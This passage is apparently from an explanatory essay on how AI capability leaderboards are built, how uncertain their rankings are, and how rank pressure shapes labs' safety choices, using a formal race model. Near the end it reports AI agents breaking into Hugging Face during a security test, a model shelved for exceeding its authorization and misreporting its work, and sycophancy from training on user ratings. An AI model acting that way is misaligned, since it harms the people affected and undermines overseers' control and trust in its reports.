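| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt (physics) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10, new version |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 6 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10, new version |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15, revised |
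| AA-LCR (long-document reasoning) | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated frontier models well enough. The company gave the same reason for dropping GPQA Diamond in version 4.2. It also wanted more realistic tasks and more private tests, to make the index harder to game. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided not to wait for version 5 because frontier models were advancing too fast.

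Version 4.2 moved 34 points of weight between tests, and Fable's lead shrank by about three points. If the scores on each test had stayed the same, Fable's average lead must have been about nine points larger on the tests that lost weight than on those that gained it. Astra scored 33.2% to Fable's 26.2% on GDP.pdf, a new test with a weight of 10%, which reduced Fable's lead by 0.7 points. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase, the other new test, so most of the shift had to come from elsewhere, probably from GDPval-AA, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench, which together lost 25 points of weight. Artificial Analysis also corrected answer keys and regraded some tests, which may account for part of the shift.

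Artificial Analysis replaced 15% of its index in version 4.3, adopting harder Terminal-Bench tasks and exchanging τ³-Banking for AutomationBench-AA, which has a private set of 657 tasks. It described both changes as early parts of version 5. Astra did better than Fable on both tests. Its lead on the new Terminal-Bench, 59.1% to 52.0%, was worth 0.7 index points, enough to matter between two models that now had the same rounded total. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

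Both September revisions helped Astra relative to Fable. They raised questions about a conflict of interest, because an investor in Artificial Analysis sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Artificial Analysis denied that this connection had influenced the index.

The published scores can't show whether version 4.2 was meant to favour OpenAI, but they don't fit a simple plan to do so, because the largest new weight went to AA-Briefcase, on which two Anthropic models ranked above Astra. Still, an operator that revises an index shortly after a launch can see how the new models score on each candidate test before it chooses the weights. Even if it acts in good faith, outsiders can't check that it ignored those scores. The operator could remove this doubt by publishing the weights before testing the models, and could show the effect of the revision by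 reporting old and new totals side by side for a while.

### First place on version 5

Version 5 replaced half of the index by weight. For the first time, most of the weight was on tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

The company's own figures confirm that the revision changed the order of some models. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Astra and Google's Argon 53 each and GPT-6.1 Sol 52. On version 5, Astra scored 57, Sol 55 and Argon 50. Each model's effort setting was unchanged.

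The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, and Artificial Analysis wrote that open models "fall further behind in v5". The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the Chinese lab Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The new tests may have revealed a weakness that the old ones missed, since Kimi scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for Astra. But because the tests had changed, the larger gap doesn't show that open models progressed more slowly that autumn. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index on the same day for comparisons over time.

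Six models led at least one of the nine tests at launch, including Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each would have come first in an index that counted only a test it led.

Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra depends on how the tests are weighted. Opus scored four points higher on FrontierCode, and Astra scored four points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test has a weight of 15%, and erasing the lead would require moving about 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving only about 7 percentage points from FrontierCode to CritPt would also erase it, although Astra's CritPt score comes from a different effort setting than its total. GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower than Opus but cost $1.27 per task instead of $10.04, so a buyer with many tasks might reasonably rank it first.

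Opus kept first place for one day. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led on four of the nine tests but trailed several models on AA-Briefcase, and it ranked second to Opus on Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 later passed Carbon with a score of 65. Its six-point lead is much harder to reverse by adjusting the weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight would erase it only if Fable's lead on the tests that lost weight were 60 points larger than its lead on the tests that gained weight. Replacing the tests could still erase a lead of this size, since Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Astra disappeared after two revisions in one month.

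## From the highest-scoring model to the leading lab

Deciding which lab is ahead requires comparing models that were released in different months and often tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to make such comparisons possible. It puts models on a single scale using more than 50 benchmarks, and a model can have a score even if it hasn't been tested on most of them.

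### One scale for different tests

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the curve used earlier to explain saturation, with a slope added. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases further.

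Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula can also be used to estimate capability from a score. If one lab's model scores 59% on WeirdML and another's scores 72% on ARC-AGI, both have an estimated capability of 150, even though the models have no test in common.

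Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because one result would be too little evidence. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks to each other. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They concede that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. The formula fit the data fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some of the scores come from the labs' own reports, which may be selective. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

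### A near-tie that reversed

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. That month, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Fable had taken first place on the ECI by one point, giving the company its first lead there in over a year. The order then changed twice in Epoch's tables. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Date | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Lead |
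|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 160 | 161 | Fable by about 1 |
| Around 1 July | 161.29 (158.43–170.30) | 161.00 (158.16–169.22) | GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.29 |
| 1 September | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) | 162.48 (159.33–165.76) | Fable by 0.77 |

Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and test results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Between the last two tables, the gap changed by 1.06 points, which is more than the lead in either table. At this level of capability, a lead of 0.29 points corresponds to an expected difference of about 0.4 percentage points on WeirdML and 0.2 on ARC-AGI.

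The intervals overlap almost completely, but the order is less uncertain than the overlap suggests. Epoch AI fixed GPT-5's score at exactly 150, yet its July table gives GPT-5 an interval from 147.33 to 156.34. That interval probably reflects movement of the whole scale between fits, which raises or lowers all the scores together without changing their order.

In Epoch AI's September table, the two reference models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is half as wide as before. Models' scores still share some error. For example, if the calculation overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark that two models took, it raises both scores.

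The uncertainty in Fable's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro depends on how strongly the errors in their scores are correlated. The September intervals imply standard errors of about 1.8 points for GPT-5.5 Pro and 2.0 for Fable. If the errors were uncorrelated, the standard error of the gap would be 2.7 points, and the chance that Fable is the more capable model would be about 61%. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would fall to 0.9 points and the chance would rise to about 82%. The 90% interval for the lead would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.97. Epoch could estimate the chance more directly by counting how often Fable comes out ahead in the 500 recalculations behind its intervals.

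### What a point is worth in time

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, one point takes about 26 days. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead in July therefore equaled about a week of progress, and Fable's lead in September about three weeks. Even if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 90% interval for Fable's lead runs from roughly two weeks behind to eight weeks ahead.

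The lag of open-weight models is much easier to measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored 157.3, which is 5.2 points below Fable, or about four and a half months of progress at the current pace. The lag is about the same when measured by release dates, since the first model to score higher than Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on 5 March. The gap would be statistically significant even if the errors were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the 90% interval for the lag would be about three to six months.

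Four months is the shortest recent lag for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released only a month before Kimi K3, came about seven months after the first model to beat its score. Epoch cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively toward benchmarks, so the true lag may be longer than the lag measured by benchmark scores.

These conversions use the field's average pace, but the field advances in jumps, so a three-week lead doesn't mean the rival will catch up in three weeks. By 1 September, twelve weeks had passed without any model in the table beating Fable, whose score was by then 2.7 points below the trend line.

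### Why first place changes so often

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's analysis, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 8 July, found 17 new leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. They stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small. In the September table, Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring only 0.3 points higher, with an interval about seven points wide. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

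The table ranks models, and a new leader often comes from the same lab as the model it replaces. The September table, which includes Fable taking first place, again shows 17 changes of leader after GPT-4. In eight of them, both models came from the same lab, so first place passed from one lab to another nine times. From 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026, OpenAI had the top model on about 73% of days, Anthropic on 23% and Google on 4%.

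OpenAI's share could mean that its models were usually better, but release dates alone can produce a similar pattern. Suppose labs A and B are equally capable and both improve by 14 points a year. A releases its best model in January, May and September, and B does so in March, July and November. Each new model has two more months of progress behind it than the rival's latest, so it takes first place by 2.3 points. The lead changes six times a year, although neither lab's research is ever ahead.

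For any number of equally capable labs with evenly spaced releases:

time at the top = time between one lab's releases/number of labs

winning margin = yearly progress × time at the top in years

Three labs that each release a model every 21 weeks would produce a new leader every seven weeks, with a margin of 1.9 points. The turnover Epoch found is therefore compatible with three evenly matched labs, but it doesn't prove that the labs were evenly matched.

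A lab that releases more often spends more time in first place. If lab A releases a model every month and lab B every six months, B leads only until A's next release, on average half a month later. A would be first about 92% of the time without being any better. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released four models in a row that each set a new high on the ECI.

Comparing each model with the trend on its release date removes part of this effect. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend line at release, and Fable was 0.5 points above it. Fable had the higher score, but it came out 47 days later, and the trend rose by 1.8 points in that time. By this measure OpenAI's model was slightly more impressive, although the difference is again too small to be sure of. A release date is also an imperfect guide to when a lab had a model working, because some labs test their models for much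 longer than others before release.

### Models that public rankings miss

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* lists a score for an early version of the model on Epoch's cybersecurity scale but not on its general one. In April, Doroshenko (2026) recorded in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index put Mythos Preview first among ten models, with 159.2. That score is on a different scale, so nobody can use it to place Mythos Preview in Epoch's table. OpenAI led the public ranking that month, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had the strongest model.

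The problem continued with later versions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that independent evaluators couldn't test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but a fallback model took over on roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' run. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

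Sometimes a lab decides not to release a model at all. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index therefore launched with GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, but without GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had expected to be its newest flagship.

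In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by another model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs that the Lean software can check. OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors. The manuscripts are evidence of an ability that no leaderboard had measured, but they aren't a score. Outsiders don't know how many problems the model failed to solve, how much the work cost or what rival labs' unreleased models could do with the same problems.

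A ranking can also include a model that customers can't use, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June. Its scores were still evidence about Anthropic's research, but they didn't help a company choosing a model that week.

Delaying a release by a couple of months is enough to affect the order. At the current pace, a lab that holds back its best model for two months appears 2.3 points weaker than it is, which is three times Fable's September lead. This hidden gap could favour any of the leading labs, so readers can't correct for it by adding the same amount to every score.

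### Price, speed and specialised strengths

Labs also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks where models did better or worse than their overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did better than predicted on programming tasks and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google more for images. The ECI can also give a highly specialised model a low score even if it excels in its field, so Epoch publishes separate scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

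The launch figures for Anthropic's November models, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, show how the leader can depend on the task:

| Test | Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
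| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

A company that wants to automate business workflows might reasonably choose Google's model, or consider the first two nearly tied and decide by price. The research result for Mythos matters only to customers whose application Anthropic approves.

A model's price can matter more than its score. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it claimed that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. It also notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. Running Fable at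 a lower effort setting would probably have narrowed the price gap, but it might also have lowered Fable's score.

Fable 5.2's first place on the Artificial Analysis index also depends on its effort setting. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads at maximum effort, but that the top models tie at 62 if Fable runs one level lower. He also found that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, mainly because it often misjudged what people wanted. Such reactions are much less systematic than a benchmark, but they concern something a customer would notice every day.

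Labs sometimes release a model mainly to make a given level of ability cheaper or faster, and a table sorted by score barely reflects either improvement. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about 17% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than its predecessor, which doesn't add to its score.

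### Which claims about labs hold up

Claims about the pace of progress are more reliable than claims about first place because they draw on many models. The leading score rose by 26 points between September 2024 and June 2026, so a three-point error in one model's score has a limited effect on the trend. Ho and colleagues estimated progress at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

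There is also good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, though the size and timing of the speedup are less certain. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizons show an acceleration of 40% in October.

Differences between large groups of labs can be clear too. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These figures cover released models that somebody tested, so they are weaker evidence about what labs in either country had not released.

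Individual labs also fall into rough groups. These were the highest-scoring models from eight of them in the September table:

| Lab | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
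| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI can't be reliably ranked against each other from these data, and the other six labs are within about two points of each other. But the gap between the two groups is more than four points. Anthropic's lead over Google, for example, is more than two standard errors even if the errors are unrelated. The data therefore provide strong support for the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest released models at the start of September, but not for the claim that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

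Even the well-supported claim should include its date. Google's entry in that table was a model from Flash, its line of smaller models. By 28 October, Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon and was first on the Artificial Analysis index.

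## How rankings shape competition between labs

A one-point lead may be weak evidence about which lab is ahead, but it can still change what labs do if managers, customers or investors act on it. Some of these effects are documented, but others are guesses repeated as fact.

### Who acts on a rank

Journalists certainly do. VentureBeat named a leader on the January index when the gap was only one or two points.

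People also bet on leaderboard rankings. On the betting site Polymarket, the market *Which company has best AI model end of June?* settled in favor of whichever company held first place on Arena. A parallel market used Arena's ranking with style control on. Its rules ordered companies by rank, then by score (including unrounded values), then alphabetically by name, so Google would beat xAI in an exact tie. These rules don't account for the margin of error.

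An earlier market, described in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, used alphabetical order as the first tiebreaker if two models shared the top score on 31 October 2025. Such ties aren't rare when a site rounds scores to whole numbers. If two models are equally good and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 4 points, their rounded scores will match about one time in ten.

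It can be safer to bet on which company leads a ranking than on which model does. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives scores and margins of error from Arena's late November ranking: 1527 ± 10 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 1520 ± 5 for its Gemini 4 Argon, and 1512 ± 6 for Meta's Muse Wonder. If the errors are independent, Carbon's lead is 1.2 standard errors over Argon and 2.5 over Muse Wonder. The votes didn't settle which Google model was better, but they were fairly good evidence that Google was ahead of Meta on this ranking.

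The effect of rankings on customers is harder to establish. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a blogger's repost of a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reports that Google had overtaken OpenAI on Arena and that Anthropic had edged ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients. It doesn't connect Anthropic's gain to any ranking. Companies may well look at leaderboards before they buy, but they also try products themselves and compare prices.

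Labs may also want good scores when investors are paying attention. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a higher benchmark score than Anthropic's best Fable model. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing alone doesn't establish a connection, and Bloomberg doesn't report that OpenAI chose the date because of these events or that the score influenced any investor.

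People familiar with OpenAI told the Journal that the company paid close attention to Arena. It also tracked how much GPT-4o added to ChatGPT's daily user numbers and promoted those figures to employees at company meetings. The claim that a high rank helps a lab recruit researchers remains a conjecture.

### OpenAI's "code red"

The best-documented case of a lab treating its rank as an internal target began in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 and passed OpenAI on Arena. In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025) described it in Fortune as an alarm over Gemini 3 and the growing competition from other labs.

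Altman told employees to focus on ChatGPT and to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. The delayed projects also included advertising and a personal assistant, according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. According to Low's copy of the Journal article, Altman's top priority was improving the models through "better use of user signals". As an example of the goal, he wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

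User signals include people's choices between two answers shown side by side in ChatGPT, which collected such choices millions of times a day. Arena runs nearly the same test, so training on these choices should also help a model on Arena. That had already happened with GPT-4o in 2024. People who worked on it told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on user signals had barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better on Arena than they expected, and GPT-4o later took first place.

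This kind of training can make a model sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. In its account of a faulty ChatGPT update from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. According to the Journal, some employees had warned earlier that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. Later, families of users who became delusional or killed themselves sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far AI caused such cases.

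Arena played a real but limited part in this. OpenAI had another strong reason to use these signals, which greatly increased daily use. The memo came months after the April update, so it can't have caused that episode. It does show that OpenAI's chief executive set a high Arena rank as a goal and wanted to reach it with a kind of training that had already caused trouble. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst of that trouble. The company said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety systems. The Journal's article appeared days after the memo, too early to show how the new push affected later models.

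The memo also shows rivalry affecting when a model is released. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week that would be ahead of Gemini. Some employees asked to delay GPT-5.2, but executives overruled them. The Journal says these employees wanted time to improve the model, which doesn't necessarily mean making it safer. Fortune (2025) reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, presented the alert as a way to "focus" and speed up improvement in chosen areas.

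### A model of a race

The worry behind such cases is that a lab will take fewer precautions in order to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turn this worry into a simple mathematical model:

1. There are n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
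3. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which runs from 0 to 1, measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

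Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, e is 1, and team A is 0.3 ahead of team B. B gets nothing if A wins, so it would drop all its precautions for even a tiny chance of winning. To beat a rival with no precautions, A can have a safety level of at most 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If A's lead were 0.05, the chance would be 95%.

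With less enmity, A can be more careful. At e = 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. B could then win only by choosing a level below 0.3, which would be worth less than 0.3 to B. If B lets A win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so B has no reason to cut its precautions. The general rule, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams, is:

leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

A near-tie is therefore the most dangerous situation. Adding teams makes a near-tie more likely, because the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1).

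If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team makes the same choice. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins become riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at this level:

safety = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also solve a third case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

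| Teams | µ | Enmity e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always the safest of the three. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other numbers. In the last row, public knowledge carries less risk than private knowledge because enmity is low and precautions affect speed a lot. So knowledge of either kind can lead teams to take risks they would avoid if they knew nothing, but publishing every lab's position doesn't always add danger.

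### Whether a leaderboard fits the race model

A leaderboard looks like the public-knowledge case, but it differs from it in several ways.

The race model has a single finish and one winner, whereas first place on a leaderboard changes every few weeks, and a lab that loses it can regain it with its next release. Losing rank therefore matters much less than losing the race, unless labs believe that a decisive finish is coming and treat the ranking as a sign of who will reach it first.

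Teams in the race model compare their capabilities (c) before they choose their precautions (s). A leaderboard ranks finished models, so its scores are closer to c − s than to c. A lab that delays a release for more safety tests looks weaker in the meantime, and nobody outside the lab can tell whether it is slower or more careful.

Leaderboards also differ from the model because their scores are noisy. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information as a possible refinement but leave it out. If labs knew that a table was pure noise, they would ignore it and be no worse off. A noisy table that everyone trusts could do more harm than an accurate one. In the earlier example with e = 1, both teams believe that A leads by 0.3. A chooses a safety level of 0.3, and B's best threat is to take no precautions. If A's true lead is only 0.2, B wins with no precautions and disaster is certain.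 If the true lead is 0.4, A wins but has taken more risk than it needed to. A team that knew about the noise would probably choose even less safety to leave itself a margin.

Real labs also know how capable their own unreleased models are but can only guess about their rivals', which is closer to the private-knowledge case. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The race model gives a reason to worry about near-ties at the top, but whether near-ties actually lead labs to cut precautions has to be checked against what labs have done.

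### Testing time and late reports

That record is thin, and most of it dates from April 2025. That month, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days for checks that had earlier taken months. Its unnamed sources blamed the pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since a shorter test can be more efficient and still miss problems.

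Safety reports also came late or not at all. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without publishing a safety report. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need its own report. Google published its first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available, and said the earlier release had been experimental.

These cases are compatible with a race, but neither lab said it was trying to protect a rank. Practice also varies over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, is dated 17 November, the day the models were released. A report published on release day gives outsiders something to check from the start, but it doesn't prove that the tests were long enough.

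### Promises that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. One new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Armstrong and colleagues describe how such responses could lead to their equilibrium, as each team lowers its safety a little, its rivals do the same, and the process repeats. OpenAI attached conditions that could interrupt this process. The company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself makes these judgments, so how much the conditions restrain it depends on how strictly it applies them.

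Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument for such a rule is that a pause by a lab without a lead mainly lets less careful rivals move ahead. The argument against it is that no lab has to stop when several are close together, which is the most dangerous situation in the race model.

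The rule also makes measuring a lead important for safety. "Significant" here presumably means large rather than statistically significant, but a lab still has to measure its lead to know that it is large. Claude Fable 5's 0.77-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September had a standard error of between 0.9 and 2.7 points. The index has an 80% chance of detecting a lead worth about two months of progress if the standard error is 0.9 points, or six and a half months if it is 2.7, so it could easily miss a lead of a month or two.

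A lab that wrongly believes it is level with its rivals will keep going when its own rule would have required it to stop. A lab that wrongly believes it is far ahead may pause and lose its position, which would make it less willing to pause again. The first mistake is more tempting, because a lab that would rather continue can always cite uncertainty about its rivals' unreleased models, and outsiders can't prove it wrong. An outside body with access to several labs' internal models could judge a lead more accurately than anyone relying on a public table.

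### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that a lab near the top will sometimes slow down despite competition. In July, its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* reports that Altman put AI safety above momentum in an interview with TIME. After further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in September. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, Bloomberg reports.

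OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it found problems with safety and alignment (how well a model does what people intend) in internal tests, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

OpenAI probably lost some prestige through this decision. GPT-6 Astra was one point behind the leader when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index appeared, so a slightly better Astra could have come first. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation. At the recent pace of progress, ECI scores rise by about 1.9 points in seven weeks, more than twice Fable's September lead.

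Competition may still affect precautions. OpenAI acted after its models had broken out of their tests and caused public embarrassment, when carrying on would also have hurt the company. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for the businesses OpenAI wants as customers, so acting served both safety and its commercial interest. A harder test would be whether a lab takes precautions against a risk that customers don't notice and that hasn't yet caused an incident.

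In September the heads of the two leading labs also called for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

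The split between the steps fits the race model quite well. A lab can let evaluators in without falling behind, but it loses its position if it slows down alone. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest agreements between teams as a way out of a dangerous equilibrium, along with joint projects and more trust. A lab gives up little by publicly calling for a slowdown, however. The pauses and the cancelled release are stronger evidence, because OpenAI lost time to them.

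### Money and national rivalry

Labs would have reasons to race even without public leaderboards, most obviously money. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing TIME, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in August at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. It describes OpenAI's decision to wind down side projects, including Sora, as a response to Anthropic's success. Money was also a major concern during the code red. The Journal warned that if OpenAI's growth kept slowing, it might be unable to pay for the computing contracts it had signed, worth up to $1.4 trillion.

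Revenue and rank are hard to separate, because a better model can improve both. Altman's decision to delay advertising suggests that he put the quality and popularity of ChatGPT above immediate income. But popularity also helps a consumer company earn money later, so the decision doesn't show that he wanted a high rank for its own sake.

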